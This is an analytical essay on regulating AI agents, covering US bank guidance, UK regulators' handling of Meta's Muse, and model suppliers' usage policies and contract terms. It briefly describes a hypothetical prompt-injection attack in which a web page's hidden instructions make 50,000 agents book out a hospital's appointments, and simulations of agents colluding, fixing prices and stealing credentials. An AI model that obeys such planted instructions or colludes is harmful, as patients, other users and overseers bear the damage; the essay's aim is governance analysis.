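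The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to bank executives, confirms the exclusion. It describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Other AI models remain in scope, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. In the example, the guidance covers the fraud model but not the agent that requests its score and decides how to act on it.

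The bulletin defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Even without the exclusion, a bank could have argued that an agent sending a payment does not produce an estimate. The bulletin doesn't define agentic or generative AI, so some systems are hard to place, such as a fraud detector that uses a language model to read payment references and then calculates an ordinary score.

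The exclusion matters less because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In a footnote to the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's vendor blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to decide on controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because agents need no governance. That is a fair reading of the footnote, which still leaves each bank to decide what good governance of an agent is.

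The exclusion probably still makes it harder for a bank's validators to insist on reviewing a language model. The 2011 guidance had no such exception, so they could cite it. Now they lack the agencies' support if a manager objects to the delay. Insurance may not make up for weak checks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that found significant gaps in standard policies, while American lawsuits about generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, presumably from a very low base.

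The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July analysis by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

### What still binds the bank

Most of the law that applies to the bank's agent concerns results, so it applies equally whether a clerk or an agent did the work. If the agent sends a customer's rent to the wrong account, the transfer is an error under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its regulations. Once she reports it, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally credits her account. The bank must correct the error even if nobody can explain why the agent made it.

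The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to the agent's other job. The bank must not report information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, and it must investigate a customer's dispute, usually within 30 days. If the agent also refused her a loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require the bank to tell her the specific reasons. Identifying them could be difficult, because the explanation a language model gives for a decision may not reflect what caused it.

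Supervisors can also act before a customer complains. Federal safety and soundness standards require a bank to have internal controls suited to its size and activities, and separate standards require it to protect customer information. An examiner could ask why an agent can send $50,000 without approval when a new employee can send only $500. If the bank's answer is poor, the agency can require a plan to fix the problem and, in a serious case, order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. The exclusion from the model guidance does not affect these powers.

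### What reaches the bank's vendor

The bank may have bought its agent from a software vendor that rents a model from a developer. In June 2023 the same three agencies issued guidance on third-party relationships, which covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. For the payments agent, the bank would need to know which model the vendor uses, whether the vendor can replace it without notice, and how staff would handle payments if the service failed. It would also have to consider the vendor's subcontractors, such as the model's developer.

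This guidance doesn't have the force of law either, and it addresses the bank. But the Bank Service Company Act lets the agencies examine services that a vendor performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The act covers clerical, bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions, which probably include handling payment disputes. An examiner could therefore look at how the vendor tests the agent and limits its access.

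It is less certain that this power extends to the model's developer, which may have no contract with the bank. The power applies only to services for banks, so it would not cover a sale of the same agent to the Sacramento property firm.

Under a rule in force since 2022, a vendor must also tell its bank customers as soon as possible if a computer-security incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a covered service for at least four hours. A bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred.

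But the banking rule, like the EU's NIS2 Directive, concerns harm to computer systems or the information in them, so it may not cover an agent that sends 4,000 payments to the wrong people while every computer works normally.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes much of this binding. Since 17 January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms have had to keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents, test their systems and include certain terms in those contracts, such as audit rights where the service supports an important function. A hosted agent would normally count as a technology service, whatever model it uses. European supervisors can also designate critical suppliers, inspect them and impose daily penalties if they don't cooperate. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google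 and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA is mainly about whether finance can keep working when technology fails or is attacked, and it has no specific test of whether an agent makes sound payment decisions.

### Muse arrives in Britain

Meta's personal agent, Muse, shops, books travel, sends email and chases refunds for its user. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2026. Seers's *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* reports that it had more than 10 million downloads by the time it reached Britain on 24 November. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that Meta has agreements with companies such as Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet, and that Muse uses a company's website when it has no direct connection to the company. Meta says that Muse cannot buy anything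 or send an email without the user's approval, and that a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted.

Meta also trained the model behind Muse, so it is both developer and application builder. Meta and the user split the deployer's role, because Meta runs the agent while the user decides which accounts to connect and what tasks to set.

#### The statement and the letter

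The regulators began setting out their position before the launch. On 30 October, four of them published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as explaining how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators will work together.

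The regulators welcomed such agents but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). They asked businesses to consider how a consumer authorises an agent, how to disclose commercial interests that influence recommendations, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

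The forum cannot enforce any of this because it is "not a standalone legal entity" (DRCF, *Call for Views*). Each member has to rely on its own statutes.

On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers with an update on their joint work and what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect firms to talk to them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess the product when they change it. The regulators also want early contact with banks and telecoms companies that are considering partnerships with agent providers.

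Only part of this is compulsory. A company must carry out an assessment under data protection law before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people, and it must be authorised under financial law before it begins a regulated activity. But it doesn't need a general licence to launch an agent in Britain.

Reassessment matters because an update to an agent can create new legal duties for its provider. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that first explains a household's spending and later recommends loans, which may make its provider a credit broker. Access to a user's inbox raises a different problem, because the inbox contains personal data about people who have never used the product.

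#### The FCA and access to bank accounts

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on the day of the launch, addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA didn't name Meta, but it warned that a company needs authorisation if its agent carries on a regulated activity, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also asked banks and other firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent has instructed.

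These warnings are backed by criminal law. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption is an offence, and separate regulations apply a similar rule to payment services.

The licensing rules seem to have affected Muse more than anything else the regulators did, without the FCA having to bring a case. The American version can read bank balances, investments and mortgage information to give personal financial guidance, but the British version cannot. Seers reports that Meta told Reuters it wants to connect Muse to British banks after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

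According to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), the FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, told WIRED that Meta had declined a suggestion to try Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a controlled setting for testing new products. Payne said that such tests normally take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about the launch only the month before. Meta replied that it had engaged constructively with regulators.

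Another experiment in the sandbox suggests what a test might have examined. An agent bought nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's, paying directly from a Lloyds Bank account through the payment company TrueLayer. The bank had agreed a mandate that limited spending per transaction and per month, and the agent never received the account's security details. Media Drum World notes that Muse pays with the customer's card, which has no equivalent limit built in for the agent. A mandate enforced by the bank would protect a customer even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or a fraudster manipulated it.

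#### The changed terms

The CMA announced on 24 November that Meta had changed Muse's consumer terms. According to Media Drum World, Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, though the terms still warn that it may give inaccurate answers or fail to complete an action as intended. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 already puts a similar promise into consumer contracts for services, so Meta may mostly have written down a right that users had anyway.

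CMA (2026) says that Meta changed the terms "following our engagement", and the regulator announced no finding that Meta had broken the law. WIRED put it more strongly, according to Media Drum World, reporting that the CMA made Meta change them.

Meta had good reason to cooperate, because since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. By November 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under this regime and imposed about £12 million in fines, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026), which also lists AI products among the CMA's new priorities.

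The CMA says it will keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. It expects Meta's marketing to match the agent's behaviour and wants users to be able to control how much the agent does alone. These expectations are based on the general duty not to mislead consumers or treat them unfairly.

#### The monitoring arrangement

On the same day, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) announced that Meta had committed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme". The ICO will be able to scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The statement gives no reporting interval and no consequence if Meta withdraws.

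Meta must comply with British data protection law whether or not it joins a voluntary scheme, and the ICO can demand information, carry out assessments, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A scheme may still give the ICO information sooner than a formal investigation would, particularly about problems that Meta has noticed but users have not. More detailed guidance on agents is due in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*).

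| Date in 2026 | Step | Power behind it | Voluntary part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | The four regulators publish a joint statement | None of its own; each regulator has its own statutes | The statement creates no new duty |
| 16 November | The regulators write to ministers | None of its own | Early contact with regulators, except where a law requires it |
| Before launch | The FCA suggests a sandbox test | None that required this test | All of it; Meta declined |
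| 24 November | The FCA warns technology companies | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000; payment services regulations | Early talks; authorisation for regulated activities is compulsory |
| 24 November | The CMA announces changes to Muse's terms | Consumer Rights Act 2015; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Meta made the changes without a formal order; fair terms are compulsory |
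| 24 November | The ICO announces the monitoring scheme | UK General Data Protection Regulation; Data Protection Act 2018 | The scheme; compliance with data protection law is compulsory |

On 30 November, after the launch, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O’Hanlon (2026), *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

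### Does autonomy reduce responsibility?

The British regulators agree that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy (Poultney, 2026). In October the ICO confirmed enquiries into recent agent testing and said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The FCA also considers a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible, even if another company supplied the system.

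A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The case was a small claim about a chatbot that only gave information, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

The regulators are right that a company keeps its legal duties when an agent does the work. But the agent's autonomy can affect whether the company has broken a duty, especially where the law requires only reasonable care. It hardly matters under a strict rule, such as an American bank's duty to correct a wrong transfer.

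If Muse orders 40 kettles for a user who asked for four, Meta could argue that it had tested the agent carefully and could not have foreseen the mistake. The user could reply that an unpredictable agent needs stronger safeguards, such as a warning about unusual quantities. The user's argument seems better when a simple check would have caught the mistake, but Meta's would be stronger if no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

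Meta could also say that the user approved the order. Media Drum World points out that people who tap "yes" on a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not theirs, so an approval step that gives users control may also make them bear more of the loss. The more orders users approve each day, the less likely they are to read each one, so the CMA is right to look at how the product works in practice as well as at its terms.

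Responsibility is clearest when a business uses an agent on its own customers. In guidance from March 2026, the CMA said a retailer is responsible for its agent even if another company built it, according to a summary by the consumer group Which? that Media Drum World reported. A personal agent acts for the buyer, so this guidance does not settle who pays when the agent misreads an instruction. Which? also said it was not yet known whether the usual card protections would apply to purchases through an AI platform. If a purchase goes wrong after the buyer's agent negotiates with the shop's agent, the parties would need records from both to find out which one made the mistake.

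### Harm to people who are not customers

Each of these regimes is based on a relationship or a particular kind of loss. American bank supervision protects depositors and banks' solvency, and the consumer statutes protect banks' customers. The CMA's work on Muse protects consumers who use it, and the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their retail customers.

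Data protection law protects outsiders the most, because it covers anyone whose personal data an agent processes. The ICO expects companies to reduce risks to "users and the wider public", as Malcolm puts it. A person whose messages sit in a Muse user's inbox has rights even if she has never heard of Muse. But the law covers only harm connected with the processing of personal data.

A malicious web page could contain hidden instructions telling any agent that visits it to request every free appointment at a hospital. If 50,000 personal agents followed the instructions, most of their users would lose nothing and might not notice, but patients would be unable to get treatment.

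The ICO could investigate because the agents gave their users' names to the hospital, and the CMA could ask whether the supplier had misled users about security. Neither regulator would be acting mainly for the patients. The FCA would probably have no role if no regulated financial service was involved. The regulators could act afterwards, but nothing they did about Muse required Meta to test for this kind of attack before launch.

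The regulators know that agents can harm outsiders. In March 2026 the DRCF published a paper describing simulations in which agents fixed prices, colluded and stole other users' credentials, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*. The forum said the paper did not indicate its members' policy.

Some outsiders already object to Muse for commercial reasons. Press Gazette's *Publishers need to fight back following launch of Muse and Dots* says that Muse reads news sites through a browser that publishers cannot easily distinguish from a human visitor, and that it ignores their instructions to automated readers. Competition law can protect businesses from a dominant company, even if they are not its customers. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CMA investigates Meta’s commercial terms*, the CMA opened a formal competition case in the autumn into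 Meta's terms for businesses, which could have let Meta use content from their websites to develop AI. That case is separate from the CMA's work on Muse's consumer terms and concerns market power rather than dangerous actions by an agent.

Financial regulators do examine one kind of large-scale harm to outsiders, the spread of losses through the financial system. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) notes that errors by agents, or abuse of them, could affect the broader economy as well as users and providers. For example, if millions of personal agents moved savings to the bank with the best rate on the same afternoon, other banks could run short of cash even though every agent had followed its instructions. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve watch for threats to financial stability, so they would have reason to study such agents, but much less reason to ask whether a bank's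 coding agent could break into a hospital's network.

Britain also has a regime for critical third parties, technology suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of its financial system. FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told firms to prepare for greater scrutiny under the regime, according to Charltons Quantum. It could bring a model developer under direct oversight, but only if the Treasury designates the company, and only for its services to the financial sector.

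Meta may also have to consider catastrophic risks from Muse under California's SB 53 if it used enough computation to train the underlying model. Even then, the hospital example would probably fall below the act's threshold for catastrophic harm.

Near-miss reporting may be the most useful development. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to extend its existing rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority and said it was becoming a national security priority too.

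A Bank of England and FCA survey found that 80% of the 105 financial firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. A bank that stopped its agent just before the agent sent thousands of wrong payments might have to tell the FCA, even though nobody had lost money. Meta would probably have no such duty for Muse unless it became a regulated firm, which could happen if it obtained a licence to connect Muse to British bank accounts.

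## Model suppliers' contract terms as rules for builders

Unlike Meta, most builders use another company's models and have to accept that company's terms. Those terms include rules for builders that the frontier laws don't. Depending on the supplier, they require human review of certain decisions, restrict agents that control dangerous equipment, and ban attacks on other people's computers. A supplier can also cut off a builder that breaks its terms, usually much faster than a regulator could act.

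A builder normally accepts two documents, a usage policy and a set of commercial terms. The commercial terms cover payment, liability and suspension, and they make the usage policy part of the contract.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced its new version on 8 October and put it into effect on 12 November, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November.

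### Uses that need a person

Both companies ban using their models for weapons, fraud and break-ins. These bans matter little to a builder with an ordinary product, which is affected more by the conditions on permitted uses.

OpenAI forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers transactions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The sensitive areas include critical infrastructure, housing, employment and credit. An earlier version referred to high-stakes "decisions", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The new wording suits agents better, because an agent may do something harmful without anyone making a separate decision.

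For the Sacramento property firm, paying a plumber's $300 invoice is probably not a high-stakes action, but closing a tenant's request about broken heating in January might be. The policy does not specify when the review must happen, so the firm could argue that a weekly check of closed requests is enough. OpenAI could reply that a review a week later is too late to help a tenant without heating.

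Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas, including hiring, credit, housing and medical advice, in which a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the customer must tell the individual that AI helped produce it. A company can skip the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim.

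The agent that screens job applicants would come under this rule now, wherever the builder sells it, while the EU's high-risk duties for the same agent begin in December 2027. Anthropic's list includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". Read literally, it requires a recruiter to review each of the 4,990 rejections in the earlier example. An employer will be tempted to have someone approve the whole list with one click, which would lead to a dispute over whether that satisfies the word "meaningfully".

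#### The power-grid agent under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has separate rules for hardware that acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, including high-voltage circuits, vehicles, industrial plant and equipment that handles hazardous chemicals. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic fails. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce any limits on things such as speed, pressure and voltage.

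These rules fit the two versions of the storm-repair agent better than most of the public law does. The planner is exempt because a dispatcher reviews its steps before operating the switches. The executor sends commands to high-voltage equipment, so the utility would need a controller that could refuse a dangerous command and a person with a stop control. If the executor lost its connection halfway through, the network would have to stay in a safe state.

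The policy section ends with a reminder that Anthropic prohibits "actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance". That could mean that no agent may operate a power grid at all. But the ban it refers to only covers disrupting infrastructure or accessing it without authorisation, so the executor is probably allowed. A utility would be sensible to get Anthropic's answer in writing.

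The executor is harder to justify under OpenAI's policy, because a person who only watches and can press a stop button may not be providing "human review" of each switch.

#### Rules for other agents

Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Its March 2026 help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples of banned conduct, including spamming emergency services, overwhelming servers with traffic and logging in to another person's account with stored credentials. The rule on responsibility makes no exception for an agent hijacked by a malicious web page. If the agents in the hospital example ran on Claude, each of the 50,000 users could therefore be in breach without knowing it.

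The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy requires human supervision of automated decisions that could materially harm a person's rights in areas such as employment, finance and housing. It also bans malware and the disruption of other people's infrastructure or services.

The licence for Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model behind Cursor's Composer, has no such rules. It is the MIT licence, common for free software, with one added condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Some open-weight licences do restrict use, such as Meta's policy for its Llama models, which forbids using them to operate critical infrastructure. But the model's developer cannot enforce these restrictions by switching off a copy that someone else is running.

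The table compares these terms. Its entries on OpenAI's liability and suspension come from OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which a newer Services Agreement appears to have replaced.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Kimi K2.5 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Weapons, fraud, attacks on others' systems | Weapons, fraud, malware, unauthorised access | Illegal activity, malware, phishing | None |
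| High-risk uses | Human review | Review by a qualified person; disclosure to the individual | Human supervision | No conditions |
| Agents | Review of high-stakes actions | Customer responsible for the agent's actions; stop control and independent limits for dangerous equipment | Same rules as for other uses | No conditions |
| Critical infrastructure | Review of high-stakes actions | No disruption or unauthorised access; equipment rules above | No disruption | No conditions |
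| Incidents the customer must report | Unauthorised use of its account or the service | Compromise of its account or an attack on it | Unauthorised use of its account | None |
| Checks on the customer | Monitoring; approval of services that resell direct access | Monitoring; reasonable requests about identity and use | Monitoring for abuse | None |
| Liability | Usually no more than 12 months' fees | Usually no more than 12 months' fees | Typically no more than 12 months' fees | None accepted |
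| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement, credible risk of harm, repeated or material violations | Suspected violation, risk to the service, legal or cost reasons | Breach of its policies | No means of suspending anyone |

The row on incidents shows the largest omission. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a customer to report promptly that its account has been compromised, but not that its agent, working from a secure account, deleted a gym firm's database. A supplier could easily add a clause requiring builders to report serious harm, which would help it learn of incidents that it must itself report under SB 53.

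### Who is "solely responsible"?

In October one large AI company went further than the others in passing risk to its customers. Its updated Commercial Terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the company's AI makes a mistake, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) by the law firm Dickinson Wright. The firm does not name the company, but it is very probably Meta, because National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes an update to a Meta contract of the same name that puts responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers. The phrase "solely responsible" does not identify Meta by itself, since OpenAI's older terms also use it to make the customer responsible for all use of the model's output.

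Meta's Commercial Terms cover any business use of its products, including advertisements, Facebook pages and WhatsApp Business accounts. Companies cannot negotiate the terms, and Meta tells those that disagree to stop using its products for business.

The update was due to take effect on 30 October. Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* reports that publishers objected to a different clause, which let Meta crawl the websites of businesses with accounts, and that Meta softened it. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that by 10 November Meta had paused its updated business and advertising terms, which were by then due on 20 November. The clause on AI mistakes therefore does not appear to be in force.

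#### Between the supplier and its customer

Suppose a furniture shop uses a supplier's agent to answer messages, and the agent promises a buyer a full refund on a $1,400 sofa, against the shop's policy. If the buyer claims the money from the shop, the shop would struggle to blame the agent. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) notes that the airline in the Air Canada case lost even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website.

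If the shop then asks the supplier to repay the $1,400, the supplier can cite the "solely responsible" clause and refuse. Without the clause, the shop could at least argue that the supplier had sold it a defective service.

That argument would often be weak anyway. British law reads a promise of reasonable care and skill into contracts for services, but a supplier can keep that promise and still provide an agent that makes mistakes. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* says that suppliers usually refuse to guarantee accuracy and that contracts for agents typically put the risk of bad output on the customer. The large American suppliers also disclaim accuracy, and they typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees, according to the trade publication Reworked.

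A builder could recover little from Anthropic under its liability cap. Suppose a small builder that pays Anthropic $30,000 a month made the agent that deleted the gym firm's database, and has to compensate the firm for its $2 million loss. The cap would limit the builder's claim against Anthropic to $360,000, or 18% of the loss. The builder would probably get nothing, because Anthropic provides the service "as is" and the terms exclude damages for lost data and lost profits.

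A builder with enough bargaining power can negotiate its own terms, and so can its customers. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests that a company buying an agent should use the contract to define which systems the agent may enter, which actions need approval and which it must never take. The contract can also require spending caps, a way to undo actions, audits, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. The Sacramento firm could ask its software supplier for a hard limit of $2,000 per invoice and $10,000 per day. The firm is less likely to get a promise of compensation if the agent ignores the limit, because that promise would expose the supplier to losses much larger than the subscription fee.

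#### An injured outsider

A contract binds only the parties to it. If an agent breaks into a clinic's booking system and deletes the appointments, a "solely responsible" clause cannot take away the clinic's right to sue the builder, the deployer or the model's developer, because the clinic has not agreed to anyone's terms.

The clinic would still need a legal ground for suing. Dickinson Wright lists negligence and product liability, and notes that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward in 2025. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over a break-in that causes a loss of at least $5,000, but it generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

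Some rights cannot be removed by contract, even between the parties. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, lets individuals cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must meet conditions such as giving prompt notice. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that a company's terms cannot override this right. If a self-employed plumber typed $95 instead of $950 and the repair agent accepted the quote immediately, he could withdraw it whatever the property firm's terms said.

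A supplier that has to pay an outsider may be able to recover the money from its customer through an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses. OpenAI's older terms made customers cover outsiders' claims related to their applications, whether or not the customer had broken a rule. Anthropic's terms make customers cover only claims related to their inputs, or to use that violates the usage policy or certain other restrictions. The 12-month cap does not apply to either indemnity, so a builder's liability to its supplier can be far larger than the supplier's ordinary liability to the builder.

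An indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay the clinic $3 million and the builder had $500,000, OpenAI would bear most of the loss despite the indemnity. In a disaster on the scale of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, almost no builder could pay. The supplier therefore has some financial reason to prevent very large harms from its customers' products, if a court would hold it liable for them.

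### How suppliers enforce their terms

OpenAI used to approve builders' products in advance. According to the changelog of its usage policies, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register applications. It said it would instead monitor for violations by automated and manual methods.

OpenAI's November 2026 policy again requires advance approval, but only for companies that give third parties direct access to its models. A company does not need approval just because it builds the models into its own product, so most application builders can still launch an agent without telling OpenAI what it does.

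Anthropic enforces its policy mainly by monitoring how customers use its models. Automatic safeguards can block a response immediately, though a block does not necessarily mean the customer has broken a rule. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer or slow, limit or suspend the customer's access. It can also ask customers who they are and how they use the service, and they must cooperate with reasonable requests.

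The strictest checks apply to cybersecurity. Anthropic allows security testing with the system owner's permission, but its real-time safeguards may block some of the work. A builder can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic runs a similar programme for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it attach extra conditions to such programmes and withdraw access. The EU's high-risk category leaves out the agent that tests networks, but that agent would probably get the closest attention under these contracts.

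Published enforcement figures do not show how well any of this works on agents. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports a propaganda case in which Anthropic said in September that it had blocked four accounts after employees and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to prepare material for RIA Novosti, Sputnik and RT. Anthropic also publishes totals of banned accounts, but these combine spammers, fraudsters and builders, so they do not show how often it has stopped a company from running a dangerous agent.

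#### What a supplier cannot see

A supplier needs data to monitor how customers use its models. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the supplier does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Others use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic says it normally has no access to a customer's instance there, including the prompts and answers.

Anthropic has reserved the right to make exceptions to both limits. It can designate particular models whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety, even if it has promised a customer zero retention and even if the customer uses a cloud platform. This lets it monitor its most dangerous models more closely. A builder that wants more privacy can choose a model that Anthropic has not designated.

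Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who use Claude through authorised resellers and to the end users of other companies' products, but Anthropic may not know who they are. The builder is often the only company that can connect a suspicious request with a real customer. Marks & Clerk warn builders that their users' conduct could put the builders in breach.

Even complete records of a conversation leave out much of what an agent does. The supplier can see the model's request for the property firm's software to pay $1,900, and the software's reply, but not whether the bank sent the money or whether anyone at the firm approved the payment. A recruiter who reads every application carefully and one who approves the whole list without looking may send the same data to Anthropic. The rule on human review is therefore among the hardest for a supplier to enforce.

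### What companies disclose about their agents

If suppliers see only part of what an agent does, customers and regulators might look at what its maker publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei et al., 2026) examined what makers publish about 30 prominent agents. Each agent was publicly available, could act with some independence, and had either attracted public interest or come from an important company. Twelve were chat products with agent tools, five were browser agents, and 13 were made for business workflows.

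The researchers recorded 45 items for each agent, including its underlying model, its permissions, how users could supervise it, and what testing its maker had disclosed. They used public documents and wrote to the companies for corrections.

The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They considered 13 of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, but the makers of only four of those had published any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own frontier models, so no company in this group that builds only on other companies' models had published such an evaluation.

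The other companies may still have done testing. A firm that sells agents to banks may show its results to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and a small builder may have relied on the model developer's tests. The sample was not random and describes the end of 2025. Less prominent builders may well publish even less, but the index cannot show that.

It does show that an outsider, such as a hospital, would usually have had to ask the company or run its own tests to find out whether a popular agent resists hidden instructions on web pages. A published evaluation isn't proof of safety either, since a company can choose an easy test.

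The index also found that almost all the agents depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Those three companies' terms therefore applied to most of the best-known agents, whereas a regulator would have to identify the builders before it could reach them one by one.

### Can contracts replace public rules?

Suppliers' contracts already apply to builders, which is the best argument for relying on them. Anthropic's new rules took effect 35 days after it announced them, and OpenAI's after 30. Both sets apply regardless of the builder's revenue, its country or how much computation it has used. Even the Sacramento property firm is subject to a usage policy if its agent runs on Claude or GPT.

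Suspension is also a stronger sanction than a fine for many builders. A company whose only product runs on one model could lose its business in a day. To suspend a customer, Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the customer has broken the policy, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Fast suspension would be valuable if an agent were attacking hospitals, but dangerous if the agent were running a water plant. That danger is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that equipment must go to a safe state when the connection fails.

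But the threat is weaker against a builder that can change suppliers. OpenAI's planned cutoff would have affected only a small share of Cursor's traffic. A builder that Anthropic has suspended for reckless behaviour can move to another supplier or download Kimi, and the terms compared here do not require Anthropic to warn anyone.

Suppliers also write their terms to protect themselves. OpenAI's usage policy covers critical infrastructure in two words of a list, but it has several paragraphs restricting the use of its models to train rival ones. OpenAI says these restrictions are for safety, because training on its outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but the ban applies only to models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own, so it also protects OpenAI from competition. Anthropic goes further and forbids customers to build any competing product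 with its services without its approval. It may also suspend a customer if serving that customer would become materially more expensive. These clauses make suspension less useful as a safety measure, because a suspended builder cannot always tell whether the supplier acted for safety or commercial reasons.

Large customers can get exceptions. OpenAI may exempt approved partners from some restrictions, and Anthropic may adjust its rules for government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Both arrangements can be reasonable, but the public may never learn their terms.

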